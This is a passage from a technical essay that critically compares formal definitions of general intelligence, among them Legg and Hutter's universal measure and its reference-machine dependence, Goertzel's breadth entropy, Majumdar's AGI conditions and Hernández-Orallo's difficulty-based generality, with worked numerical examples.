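Leike and Hutter give the example of guessing bits, where a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than tossing a coin. AIXI does succeed at this task if it maximizes only the next reward, because threats about the future then have no effect on it. Leike and Hutter also mention a class of environments where no mistake is permanent and the agent must become ever more far-sighted. In these environments, the optimal policy under any prior eventually does as well as possible.

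### What happens to the scores

The same constructions change the scores that Υ gives. Leike and Hutter prove three results:

- AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as one likes to the minimum on the original measure (Corollary 13).
- For any version of AIXI, some other machine gives it a score near 0 and gives certain rivals a score near 1 (Corollary 14).
- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some machine puts it as close as one likes to the top score (Corollary 15).

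The proof of Corollary 14 uses only the two doors. If AIXI goes left first, the designer puts hell on the left and heaven on the right, and gives this environment a weight of 0.999. Any agent that always goes left first, including AIXI, then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that always goes right first scores at least 0.999. Υ still covers all computable environments, but the first action determines nearly the whole score.

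Corollary 15 compares a policy only with the best score possible under the same weights. An agent that does nothing comes close to that score because almost all the weight lies on an environment that punishes any agent that acts. The agent's rewards may still be small.

The ranking of any two deterministic agents that act differently in some environment also depends on the reference machine. A designer can reverse it by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment that, once the agents' actions differ, rewards one forever and gives the other nothing. This is the same kind of environment that makes every policy Pareto optimal.

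These theorems show that a bad machine exists for each purpose, which rules out a general theorem that the choice of machine hardly matters for agents. They give no evidence that ordinary programming languages are dogmatic, so they do not refute Legg and Hutter's expectation about simple machines. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to behave optimally.

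### Ranking without weights

In the four contexts, the generalist ranks above the lopsided agent under any weights. No policy outranks another in this way across the class of all computable environments, where every policy is Pareto optimal. For example, the class contains a fifth context in which the lopsided agent scores 1 and the generalist scores 0.

Leike and Hutter point out that the environment in their proof needs only finitely many states, so their result also holds for much smaller classes of environments that include this kind. It also applies to policies that no program can carry out, because the environment has to store only one of the policy's actions.

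Belot's result that every computable prediction rule has a better rival is consistent with this, because his standards of success concern the long run and ignore early mistakes. Pareto optimality in Leike and Hutter's sense counts every reward, so the rival does worse than the original rule in an environment that punishes it for the first action on which they differ. Ignoring early performance therefore makes it possible to rank some agents without weights, but such a ranking is of little use to anyone with limited time.

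### Choosing a better machine

The invariance theorem already excludes some universal machines, such as one in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) that accepts programs only as long rows of 1s. It can run any program, but no constant limits how much longer its programs are than those of other machines. Legg and Hutter suggest also limiting the machine's own complexity, measured by its number of states and symbols. This would exclude machines with elaborate built-in threats, but many small machines would remain and might still rank agents differently.

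Leike and Hutter extend Hutter's proposal to accept a new machine only if it and a standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. Their figures show that this excludes little. The indifference machine for a lifetime of 1,000 steps needs up to 1,000 extra bits to run programs for the standard machine, so a moderate limit would rule it out. The dogmatic machine with a threshold of 0.01 needs only about seven. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mainly on the complexity of the policy the dogmatic machine enforces, which is very low for a policy such as "always go left". Leike and Hutter add that the method still requires someone to choose the standard machine.

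Müller tried to avoid the choice of reference machine with a random process that moves from one machine to another, with a probability that depends on the length of the interpreter between them. The machines where this process spends most of its time would count as natural. Leike and Hutter report that the attempt failed because the process has no stable long-run distribution.

Averaging over many machines does not remove the choice either. The average of several universal priors is another universal prior, and someone has to decide how much each machine counts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which studies predictors that combine many machines, concludes that any class of machines with good properties for induction must not allow arbitrary weights over machines.

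People could instead settle on one machine by convention. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes this for prediction, provided that everyone can agree on a "Schelling point", an option that stands out enough for people to choose it without discussion. They could still write programs in their preferred languages by including an interpreter. A convention would let researchers compare their scores. But unlike switching from metres to feet, switching machines may change which of two agents ranks higher.

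Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses language models as reference machines. A program is a prompt, and its length in bits depends on the probability the model assigns to its words. A prompt with a probability of one in a thousand has a length of about ten bits. To this length he adds the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model processes in reaching its answer, following a measure by Leonid Levin that counts running time as well as length.

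On a bare Turing machine, a program for the sequence "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro" would have to contain the names or a map. A language model can continue the sequence from the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Hernández-Orallo describes this as fixing the representations to human culture. Doing so makes the choice of machine less arbitrary for people who share the culture, but it means abandoning the aim of a measure that favours no culture or species.

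His test also avoids some of the dependence by excluding ambiguous questions. For example, it excludes the sequence *a, b, b, c, c* because "the *n*th letter *n* times" gives another *c*, while "one *a*, then each letter twice" gives *d*, and the two rules are about equally long. Legg and Hutter noted the same advantage in an earlier version of the test. However, the test covers only sequence continuation, and Υ must include ambiguous cases because it covers every computable environment.

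Two other proposals include a judgement about which environments matter. Hibbard's lower limit on program length would exclude an environment to which a designer had given a very short code. Sunehag and Hutter, whose work *From Grind to Grasp* summarises, start from one machine and build others on which the most useful programs are short. The resulting machine depends on somebody's judgement of what is useful, so two people with different needs would build different machines.

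### Bennett's objection about the interpreter

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the trouble with AIXI is a sign of a deeper mistake, the belief in intelligent software. He calls this belief "computational dualism", after Descartes's view that the mind is a separate substance acting on the body. Software does nothing until an interpreter, such as a processor, turns it into events in the world. He writes the result as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ the interpreter and *f*₃ the world in which the goal lies. How well the software performs also depends on *f*₂, so a claim about the performance of *f*₁ alone is subjective.

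The forum post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* accepts the related criticism that AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. Its author had earlier claimed to rebut nearly all criticisms of AIXI, but now calls that a drastic overstatement and considers many of them roughly correct, though not formal enough. The post still defends AIXI as a model for research and suggests that a small modification might solve the problem. It points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing their minds were separate from their bodies.

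Bennett's objection has less force against Υ than against AIXI. The agent in Υ is a complete rule from histories to actions, so it includes a robot's processor, programming language and code. If the same code behaves differently on two processors, they count as two agents with separate scores. The objection does apply to a score assigned to the code alone, and to AIXI as a design, because AIXI uses a reference machine in its own reasoning. But even if the agent includes its interpreter, the weights in Υ still depend on the reference machine used to measure the environments' complexity.

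Bennett therefore replaces program length with weakness. He describes a mind as part of its environment and starts from a finite vocabulary of facts that a particular body, such as one computer, can realise. A task consists of inputs and their correct outputs, and a policy is a statement that restricts the possible outputs. The learner should choose the weakest of the policies that give exactly the correct outputs in the known examples. The weakest policy is the one compatible with the most statements in the vocabulary. He argues that no other way of choosing lets the learner learn from fewer examples, and treats this as an objective upper limit on intelligence.

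The limit holds for a fixed vocabulary and for tasks drawn with equal probability. A finite vocabulary makes equal probabilities possible, and Bennett defends them by arguing that unequal ones would imply an environment biased toward some goals. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald asked Wolpert to justify this kind of assumption. A different vocabulary also changes the list of possible tasks and the number of statements compatible with each policy.

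## Weighting contexts by relevance, and separating breadth from level

A reference machine and a vocabulary like Bennett's both indirectly determine which contexts count most. In 2010, Goertzel made the weighting an explicit part of the definition, so anyone who uses his measures has to supply the weights for environments and goals. He also separated an agent's level (how well it does on average) from its breadth (how widely its success extends). The weighted averages in the previous section measure only the level.

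### Chosen weights for environments and goals

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the 2010 measures. He calls the basic one "pragmatic general intelligence":

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(*g*, μ) × τ(*g*, μ, |*T*|) × *V*(π, μ, *g*, *T*)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(*g*, μ) is the weight of goal *g* in that environment. *V* is the total reward the agent π can expect if it pursues *g* in μ during the time interval *T*. The factor τ is 1 if *T* is a sensible length for judging the goal, and 0 otherwise. For example, a minute is too short to judge a taxi journey across town.

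A goal's weight depends on the environment because people often want to reach the station when they are in a town and never when they are playing chess. Suppose the town has a weight of 0.8 and a chess club 0.2. In the town, reaching the station has a weight of 0.75 and saving fuel 0.25, while winning is the only goal in the club. A taxi driver who scores 0.9 at reaching the station, 0.6 at saving fuel and 0.1 at chess has a total of 0.68. Deep Blue scores 1 at chess and 0 on both driving goals, for a total of 0.2. If the chess club's manager swaps the weights of the two environments, the driver's total falls to 0.245 and Deep Blue's rises to 0.8.

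Goertzel's agents receive their goal as an input, so a low score is more likely to mean that the agent could not do the task. Legg and Hutter's measure is close to a special case of Goertzel's, in which simpler environments get more weight and each environment has its own fixed goal.

The factor τ only includes or excludes an interval, so a goal with ten sensible durations counts ten times in the sum. Goertzel notes that the definition applies only if the sum converges. The sum may diverge because an interval can start at any step, and an agent that kept succeeding could add to its total forever. In the table of four contexts, each context has one fixed duration and a score between 0 and 1, so the sum is the same weighted average as in the previous section.

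### Dividing by cost

"Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" also accounts for the resources an agent uses. Goertzel multiplies the agent's expected reward in each context by the sum of η(*Q*)/*Q* over all possible values of *Q*, where η(*Q*) is the probability that the agent uses *Q* units of resources in that context. When the amount used is certain, this is the same as dividing the expected reward by that amount.

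The calculations from here on apply the published formulas to invented agents and are not Goertzel's. If the generalist uses 10 units in every context and the weak all-rounder uses 1, the generalist's efficient score is 0.4/10 = 0.04 and the weak all-rounder's is 0.1/1 = 0.1. By this measure, the weak all-rounder is two and a half times as intelligent, although it performs only a quarter as well in every context.

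This ranking makes sense if the results of low-cost agents add up. Ten slow letter-sorting machines, for example, may sort more letters than one fast machine that costs as much as all ten. But ten weak chess players do not combine into one strong player. The quotient also has no upper limit. An agent that scores 0.001 by luck at a cost of 0.0001 units gets an efficient score of 10, while an agent that performs perfectly at a cost of 1 unit gets only 1.

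Variable resource use also raises the score. Consider two agents that both earn 0.4 and use 10 units on average. One always uses 10 units and has an efficient score of 0.04. The other uses 1 unit half the time and 19 units the other half, and has an efficient score of about 0.21. The formula averages 1/*Q*, so the 1-unit runs raise the score by far more than the 19-unit runs lower it.

Goertzel combines memory, time and energy into the single number *Q* for simplicity, but this requires choosing how much each counts relative to the others. One agent might need 1 second and 9 gigabytes, and another 5 seconds and 1 gigabyte. If a second counts as much as a gigabyte, their totals are 10 and 6. If it counts as much as ten gigabytes, the totals are 19 and 51, and the first agent now has the lower total.

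He also suggests avoiding the division by treating low resource use as a separate objective. One agent then outranks another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither the generalist, which uses 10 units, nor the weak all-rounder, which uses 1, outranks the other, but both outrank an agent that scores 0.1 using 10 units. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality also avoids the division, by fixing the machine and comparing only what programs achieve on it.

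### Breadth as entropy

For breadth, Goertzel starts from a fuzzy set, meaning a set to which things can belong to some degree. Each agent has a fuzzy set of the contexts in which it is intelligent. A context's degree of membership, *s*, is the agent's expected success per unit of resources there. Goertzel multiplies *s* by the context's weight, *w*, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

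*p*(context) = *w* × *s* / (sum of *w* × *s* over all contexts)

An agent's "intellectual breadth" is the entropy of these shares:

breadth = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Entropy is 0 if a single context supplies all of the agent's weighted success. It is highest if every context supplies the same amount, and is then 1 bit for two contexts, 2 bits for four and 3 bits for eight. If costs are the same everywhere, they cancel out, and the four agents have these values:

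| Agent | Shares from A, B, C and D | Breadth in bits | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Generalist | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.4 |
| Weak all-rounder | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.1 |
| Lopsided agent | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 |

In 2010, Goertzel offered his measure of generality as a rigorous way to distinguish general AI from narrow AI. Here it ranks the generalist above the specialist, while the average ranks the specialist higher. But it gives the generalist and the weak all-rounder the same value, because the generalist's scores are all four times the all-rounder's, which leaves the shares unchanged. Goertzel therefore calls breadth "largely orthogonal" to level.

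Breadth and level are not completely independent. To reach a breadth of 2 bits, an agent needs the same weighted success in all four contexts, and in C and D this cannot exceed 1/8, the weight of each. Its average therefore cannot exceed 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. An agent that scores 1 in every context has a breadth of only 1.75 bits.

The result for the lopsided agent is a more serious problem. The generalist does at least as well as the lopsided agent in every context and better in two, but has a lower breadth. Entropy is highest when all the weighted contributions are equal, and a context with a large weight can contribute the same as one with a small weight only if the agent does worse in it. The lopsided agent has the highest breadth because it scores lowest where the weight is largest. It scores 0.1 in A and 0.4 in C, which has a quarter of A's weight.

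Improvement can therefore lower an agent's breadth. If the lopsided agent learns to score 0.4 in A and stays the same elsewhere, its breadth falls from 2 bits to about 1.66. If it then improves from 0.2 to 0.4 in B, its scores match the generalist's and its breadth rises to 1.75 bits.

If an agent does equally well in every context, its breadth equals the entropy of the weights. The figure of 1.75 bits therefore depends only on the chosen weighting, and an agent that scored 0.001 in every context would have the same breadth.

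Differences in resource use can affect breadth in the same way as differences in success. Suppose the generalist uses 4 units of resources in A, 2 in B and 1 in each of C and D. Its success per unit is then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the same as the lopsided agent's scores, and its breadth rises to 2 bits. It still scores 0.4 in every context, so the extra quarter of a bit comes from its higher resource use in the contexts with more weight.

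### One context or twelve

Breadth also depends on how a tester divides the world into contexts. Suppose A is chess, and the tester replaces it with two contexts, playing White and playing Black, each with a weight of 1/4. Every agent scores the same in both as it did in A. The averages stay the same, but the specialist's breadth rises from 0 to 1 bit. The generalist and the lopsided agent now both have 2.25 bits, so the lopsided agent has lost its lead even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

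Splitting a context into *k* equal parts adds *p* × log₂ *k* bits to an agent's breadth, where *p* is the share of its weighted success that comes from that context. Splitting A therefore adds most to the specialist's breadth, because all of its success comes from A. If the tester divides chess into twelve contexts, perhaps by opening, the specialist has about 3.58 bits, the generalist 3.54 and the lopsided agent 2.90. The specialist then has the greatest measured breadth of the four agents, although it can still only play chess.

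Goertzel's definition makes such splits hard to avoid, because a context includes a time interval. The same goal in the same environment counts as two contexts if it makes sense to judge it over both ten steps and twenty.

A standard quantity called relative entropy removes the dependence on equal splits. It compares each context's share of the agent's success with that context's weight:

unevenness = Σ *p* × log₂(*p*/*w*)

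This is 0 for any agent that does equally well in every context. It is 0 for the generalist and the weak all-rounder, 0.25 for the lopsided agent and 1 for the specialist. Dividing chess into twelve equal parts changes none of these values, because each part's share and weight shrink by the same factor. A split still matters if the agent performs differently across the parts, for example if the specialist plays well only as White.

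This version, like any measure of evenness alone, still ranks the weak all-rounder above the lopsided agent. An agent can become less even by improving at one thing without getting worse at anything else, and few people would say that this made it less general. Breadth in this sense helps describe an agent alongside its level, but it cannot be used on its own to rank agents by generality.

### Generality as expected performance

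Other proposals define generality as the average itself. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) define a model's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from some distribution of tasks. They prefer this to approaches that assume either that a fixed set of tasks stays representative or that a hidden property called intelligence explains success on all tasks, because expected performance requires neither assumption.

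They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains his robot for average performance across all three sports, and it learns skills that transfer between them. Another trains hers only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity fits the sports' conflicting demands.

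But a high average does not guarantee that a robot can play all three sports. A robot that scores 1 at handball, 1 at badminton and 0 at polo averages 0.67, while one that scores 0.6 at each averages 0.6. An engineer choosing between these two designs for the best average would build the robot that cannot play polo. Expected performance measures level, and by this definition the specialist is the most general of the four agents in the table.

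Dhar and colleagues recognise part of the problem, pointing out that two systems can have the same average even though one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They conclude that an evaluation should not rely on the average alone, and add a measure of how success is distributed over levels of difficulty. Their paper therefore uses "generality" for two quantities, one of which the specialist can maximise by excelling at a single heavily weighted task.

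They also argue that testing on many tasks gives better guarantees about new ones, with an error bound that shrinks by a factor of about √*n* for *n* tasks. With 100 tasks, the bound would be about a tenth of the bound for one. This makes the estimate of the average more reliable, but the added precision gives no further information about breadth.

### Majumdar's conditions

In a 2026 preprint, Majumdar argues that the statement "this agent is an AGI" is incomplete unless it specifies a family of tasks, a weighting of those tasks, a measure of success, and a budget for computation, memory, practice, time and the use of outside tools. Given these, Majumdar counts an agent as an AGI if it meets nine conditions, including breadth, learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, and staying within constraints such as safety rules.

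Unlike entropy, his breadth condition sets a pass mark and an allowed failure rate, which is the largest share of tasks, by weight, on which the agent may miss the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.4, the generalist passes in contexts with a total weight of 1, the specialist in 1/2, the lopsided agent in 1/4 and the weak all-rounder in none. Getting better at a task never lowers this total weight, and splitting a context into equal parts does not change it.

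Measuring breadth this way requires an arbitrary threshold. With a pass mark of 0.5, the specialist still passes in half of the contexts by weight, and the other three agents pass in none. With a pass mark of 0.1, those three pass everywhere, so the lopsided agent and the weak all-rounder count as being as broad as the generalist.

Two of Majumdar's other conditions can penalise better agents. Practice on other tasks must raise an agent's average score by at least a fixed margin, and so must access to outside tools. If the margin is 0.1 and scores cannot exceed 1, an agent that already averages 0.95 without practice or tools fails both conditions. Even an agent that scored 1 on every task from the start could not be an AGI under this definition.

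Majumdar proves that whether an agent is an AGI can depend on the weighting (Theorem 6.1). His proof puts all the weight first on a task the agent does well and then on one it does badly. The specialist, for example, averages 1 if all the weight is on A and 0 if it is all on B. He concludes that generality is always relative to a distribution of tasks.

Some comparisons still hold under every weighting of a given list of tasks, such as the one between the generalist and the lopsided agent. Majumdar proves a related result (Theorem 6.4), that an agent's average under the worst possible weighting equals its lowest task score. This lowest score can be found without choosing a weighting, although Majumdar presents the theorem as evidence that no notion of AGI can be independent of the weighting. The lowest score is 0.4 for the generalist, 0.1 for both the lopsided agent and the weak all-rounder,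 and 0 for the specialist.

The lowest score depends too heavily on the list of tasks. Majumdar notes that adding a single hostile task can determine the result. If the list includes all computable environments, every agent's lowest score is 0, because at least one of those environments gives no reward whatever the agent does.

### How much a small shift in the weights can change

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the weighting can destroy an agent's general intelligence. He measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two weightings give to the same set of tasks. For example, moving 0.05 of the weight from A to B gives a distance of 0.05.

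An average cannot change suddenly under such shifts. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, a shift of ε changes an agent's average by at most ε. For each threshold between 0 and 1, there is a total weight of the tasks on which the agent scores at least that much. The agent's average is the area under the curve of these totals plotted against the threshold. The shift changes each total by at most ε, and the thresholds cover a range of length 1, so the area changes by at most ε.

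Moving 0.05 of the weight from A to B lowers the specialist's average from 0.5 to 0.45 and leaves the generalist's unchanged. The specialist would lose its lead only after a shift of 0.1. More generally, a shift of ε can change the difference between two agents' averages by at most 2ε, so an agent that leads by more than 2ε stays ahead.

A pass-or-fail verdict can change abruptly. Majumdar's proof assigns a share η of the total weight to a task that the agent fails, and scales down the weights of all the other tasks to make room. The agent's failure rate is then at least η, which breaks the breadth condition if η is larger than the allowed failure rate. Theorem 6.2 includes this requirement. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, the proof works only for shifts larger than 0.1, so it doesn't support the claim about arbitrarily small shifts.

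The verdict is more fragile when the agent's margin is smaller. An agent that fails on 2% of the tasks by weight, when the limit is 10%, still passes after any shift of up to 0.08. If it fails on exactly 10%, the smallest shift towards a task it fails changes the verdict. This doesn't mean that the agent's ability is fragile, just as scoring exactly the pass mark in an exam doesn't mean that a candidate's knowledge is fragile.

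A change of reference machine that alters code lengths by only a few bits may still change the weights substantially. The two sets of codes in the previous section differ by at most two bits for any context, but the total variation distance between the resulting weightings is 0.5.

A further theorem in the preprint overstates how easily an agent loses its robustness. Under the robustness condition, a disturbance, such as noise or a rewording of the task, must rarely lower the agent's score by more than a small amount. Majumdar claims that an agent fails this condition whenever some disturbance causes a larger drop on any positive share of the tasks (Theorem 6.5). The proof is valid only if the condition allows no exceptions. If it allows exceptions on 10% of the tasks, an agent can still meet it when a disturbance causes a larger drop on 1% of them.

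### Practice scores and finite tests

Majumdar uses a known result from learning theory to bound the gap between an agent's score on the tasks it practised on and its score on new ones. If the agent adapts to *n* tasks drawn at random from the weighting, the average gap is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* measures how much information the agent retains about those particular tasks (Theorem 6.3). For 1,000 tasks and 10 bits of retained information (about 6.9 nats, the unit used in the formula), the bound is about 0.12.

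The formula implies that when *I* is small, gains in practice are good evidence of gains elsewhere, but he infers that they are poor evidence. An agent that retains little about the particular tasks can't have memorised their answers, so its practice score should be close to its true average. His warning applies to agents that retain a great deal, since they may do well in practice from memory alone.

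Majumdar also presents a theorem that no finite set of observations can settle whether an agent is an AGI for every possible weighting (Theorem 6.6). This is plausible for borderline cases, since no realistic number of tests will distinguish an agent that fails on 10% of the tasks from one that fails on 10.001%. But his proof compares a weighting under which the agent need never fail with one under which it fails more often than the limit allows, and these can be distinguished by testing. An agent that fails on 20% of the tasks has about a one in 70,000 chance of passing 50 randomly chosen ones in a row.

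### Can a program certify generality?

Majumdar's most ambitious claim is that no program can certify general intelligence, even one that the agent itself runs (Theorem 7.1). He relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

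Rice's theorem builds on Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program stops. For any program *X*, one can write an agent that first runs *X* to the end and then behaves in a very general way. If *X* never stops, the agent never acts. A program that could always determine whether an agent was general could therefore determine whether any *X* stops, so no such program can exist.

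Majumdar's agents, however, must stay within a budget. If an agent has limited time for each action, a certifier can run it until the time is up and record what it does. An agent still running *X* at that point has failed to act. With a fixed number of steps in each of the table's four contexts and a computable scoring rule, a program could calculate all the scores and their weighted average, although this might take far too long in practice.

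If the list of tasks is infinite but the weights are computable, a finite part of the list holds at least 99.9% of the weight, and the rest can change the average by at most 0.001. The certifier can make this margin as small as it likes by including more tasks, so it would be unable to decide only if the average exactly equalled the pass mark. Some of Majumdar's other conditions, such as robustness against infinitely many disturbances, could be harder to check, but Rice's theorem does not prove that they are undecidable for agents with a budget.

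Rice's theorem does apply to agents with no time limit, but it rules out only a certifier that gives the right answer about every agent. A cautious certifier could approve an agent only when it found a proof, and leave the rest undecided. Majumdar concludes that plans for an AI to improve itself are ill-posed if they depend on the AI certifying its own general intelligence or that of its successor. But an AI that had to check its successors could restrict itself to designs it could check.

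Despite these objections, the main requirement of Majumdar's definition still holds. A claim that an agent is general should specify the tasks, their weights, the measure of success and the budget, because these can change whether the agent counts as general. He says predictions of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify these things too.

### Who chooses the weights

Letting users choose the weights is easiest to justify when they will rely on the agent. Someone buying a robot for a warehouse knows which jobs come up there and has no reason to care how it does at chess. Majumdar's definition and Goertzel's both allow such weights, but the resulting score measures usefulness to that user, which may have little to do with generality. If all the weight is on chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum. A high average supports a claim of generality only if the weighting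 covers many different kinds of context.

Weighting contexts only by how often they occur can also be misleading. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has an engine failure and the rest are normal. A pilot who scores 1 on normal flights and 0 when an engine fails averages 0.999, while a pilot who scores 0.99 in both situations averages 0.99. Almost any passenger would choose the second pilot, but that pilot has the higher average only if engine failure gets a weight above 0.01, more than ten times its frequency. Flight records can't supply this weight, because someone has to judge how bad a crash is compared with a slightly worse normal flight.

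Theorists need weights that do not depend on a single user. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposed an "Embodied Communication Prior", which characterises general intelligence in the setting of embodied social interaction. He wanted the characterisation to be neither too mathematically general nor too human-like. There is a clear reason to use this weighting for agents that live and communicate with others in a shared physical world, but much less reason to use it for an agent that only proves theorems.

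Goertzel's 2010 paper also describes a way to estimate his measures by observing a real system in its real environment. If the weights come from the same observations, the system's usual surroundings will influence the result. A chess computer used only at a chess club would get a high score because the observations would include only chess, even though such a narrow system deserves a low score. Estimates of generality should therefore include contexts that the agent does not normally meet.

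Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of evaluation, which lets the list keep up with changing uses. But a sample has to represent some larger population of tasks, and choosing that population again raises the question of how to weight different tasks. For example, the sample that best represents what people ask language models to do today may leave out almost everything a nurse or an electrician does.

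Whoever chooses the weights should do so before seeing the scores. A developer who chooses them afterwards can deliberately introduce the kind of bias Hibbard studied, in which a measure's distribution of environments favours some agents. The specialist's developer can put it ahead of the generalist by giving A any weight above 0.4, while the lopsided agent's developer can achieve at most a tie, by putting all the weight on C and D.

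Publishing the score and the resources used in each context reduces the power of whoever chooses the weights. Readers can apply their own weights, and groups that disagree can check whether their disagreement changes the ranking. If one group gives A a weight of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3, both will rank the generalist above the specialist, so they don't need to settle which weight is right.

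## Comparing agents by difficulty and by votes

Some proposals arrange tasks by difficulty and see how far up the scale an agent succeeds. Others count each environment as a vote for the agent that does better in it. Both avoid taking a single weighted average over all contexts, but someone still has to decide what counts as difficult or which groups of environments are enough to win the vote.

### Success plotted against difficulty

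An agent with limited resources cannot solve everything. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, therefore call an agent fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low that level is. They plot the agent's average success, ψ(*h*), against the difficulty *h*, and calculate two numbers from the curve:

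capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

spread *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), where *M* = ∫ *h* × ψ(*h*) d*h*

Capability is the area under the curve. For a given capability, *M* is larger if more of the success is on hard tasks. Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread, so it is highest when *S* is 0.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, divided into ten levels. One agent solves every task in levels 1 to 5 and none above, another solves half the tasks at every level, and a third solves only tasks in levels 6 to 10.

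| Agent | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of levels 1 to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Half of every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All of levels 6 to 10 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

A plain average over the ten levels gives all three agents 0.5. The last column compares *S*² with Ψ(10 − Ψ), its value on this scale for a flat curve of the same capability. The published formula takes a square root, which must keep the sign of the difference for the result to range from −1 to 1.

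If success never rises with difficulty, the spread is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the agent starts to fail. Suppose half the tasks at each level are chess problems and half are translations, and the second agent solves every chess problem but cannot translate. Its failure points are 0 for translation and 10 for chess, and their standard deviation is 5. But an agent that gets a random half of the tasks right has the same curve, so the measure doesn't distinguish between the two agents.

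Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't measure generality simply by how evenly an agent succeeds across tasks, because that ignores difficulty. In their example, two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first scores something on every task, while the second fails two completely. Judged by the variance of their scores, 0.016 and 0.203, the first looks more general. But the second agent's failures are on difficult items, while the first fails on easy and difficult items alike, including every item in one domain.

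Fully general agents are easy to compare, and ranking them doesn't require weighting the tasks. If such an agent solves a task, it also solves every easier one, so the more capable of two such agents solves everything the other does.

The generality score alone has the same problem as entropy-based breadth, because an agent can lower it by improving. Suppose the agent that solves levels 1 to 5 also learns to solve half the tasks in levels 6 to 10. Its capability rises from 5 to 7.5, but its spread rises from 0 to 2.5. An agent that solves only level 1 has a spread of 0 and would count as more general than the improved agent. The score therefore has to be read together with capability.

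### People, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to results from many tests. The table gives the mean normalised generality for some of these tests and its correlation with capability.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Program length and running time | 0.41 | 0.32 |
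| Object recognition | People, macaques, neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems, compared with a human | Other agents' results | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Other agents' results | 0.74 | 0.13 |

In the maze test, about 13% of the people had negative generality, because they did better on hard mazes than on easy ones. In the letter series, two programs designed around arithmetic progressions were very capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult series and missed easy ones that followed other patterns. In object recognition, people came first on both measures. Unlike any of the neural networks, people and macaques were always right more than 60% of the time on the least distorted images.

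In a simple test of learning from rewards, a group of learning programs had higher generality than a group of people and about the same capability, so people were not the more general group in every test. All these systems date from 2021 or earlier, so the results do not describe current AI.

The tests also bear on Charles Spearman's hypothesis that general intelligence shows up less strongly in more able people. If generality fell as capability rose, the two would correlate negatively, but most of the correlations were not negative. The object-recognition correlation is weak evidence because the test covered a narrow range of difficulties. A capable agent near the top of such a range has few failures left, and the authors think this may have caused the high correlation.

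### Can difficulty be independent of the agents?

The order of difficulty can reverse an agent's score. The specialist in the table of four contexts succeeds only in A. If A is the easiest of the four, the specialist is fully general, with a normalised generality of 1. If A is the hardest, the specialist scores −1, although it behaves in the same way.

A tester can estimate a task's difficulty by counting how many other agents fail at it, but the result then depends on who those agents are. Suppose nine agents solve only task X and a tenth solves only task Y, which makes Y the harder task. If someone adds twenty copies of the tenth agent, 21 of the 30 agents solve Y and nine solve X, so X becomes harder. This method also guarantees that the group's average success falls as difficulty rises, which may partly explain the high generality in the last two rows of the table.

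*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines a task's difficulty without referring to other agents. Difficulty is the logarithm of the number of computing steps needed to find an acceptable policy, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. If the easiest acceptable policy to find is a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, a blind search through the roughly one million programs of that length would take about a billion steps, so the difficulty is about 30 in base-2 logarithms.

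The definition requires a decision about what counts as acceptable. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, an animal sees two panels and has to choose the one with fewer dots. Always choosing the left panel is right about half the time, so a pass mark of 50% makes the task trivial, while a pass mark of 95% requires something like counting. When outcomes are partly random, the search must run each candidate several times to check that its success wasn't luck, which adds to the difficulty.

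The definition applies to whole tasks, not directly to single questions. The sum 30 + 0 looks easier than most, but a program that only has to answer one sum can store the answer, however hard the sum is. A question is therefore easy or hard only as part of a larger task, such as adding any two numbers.

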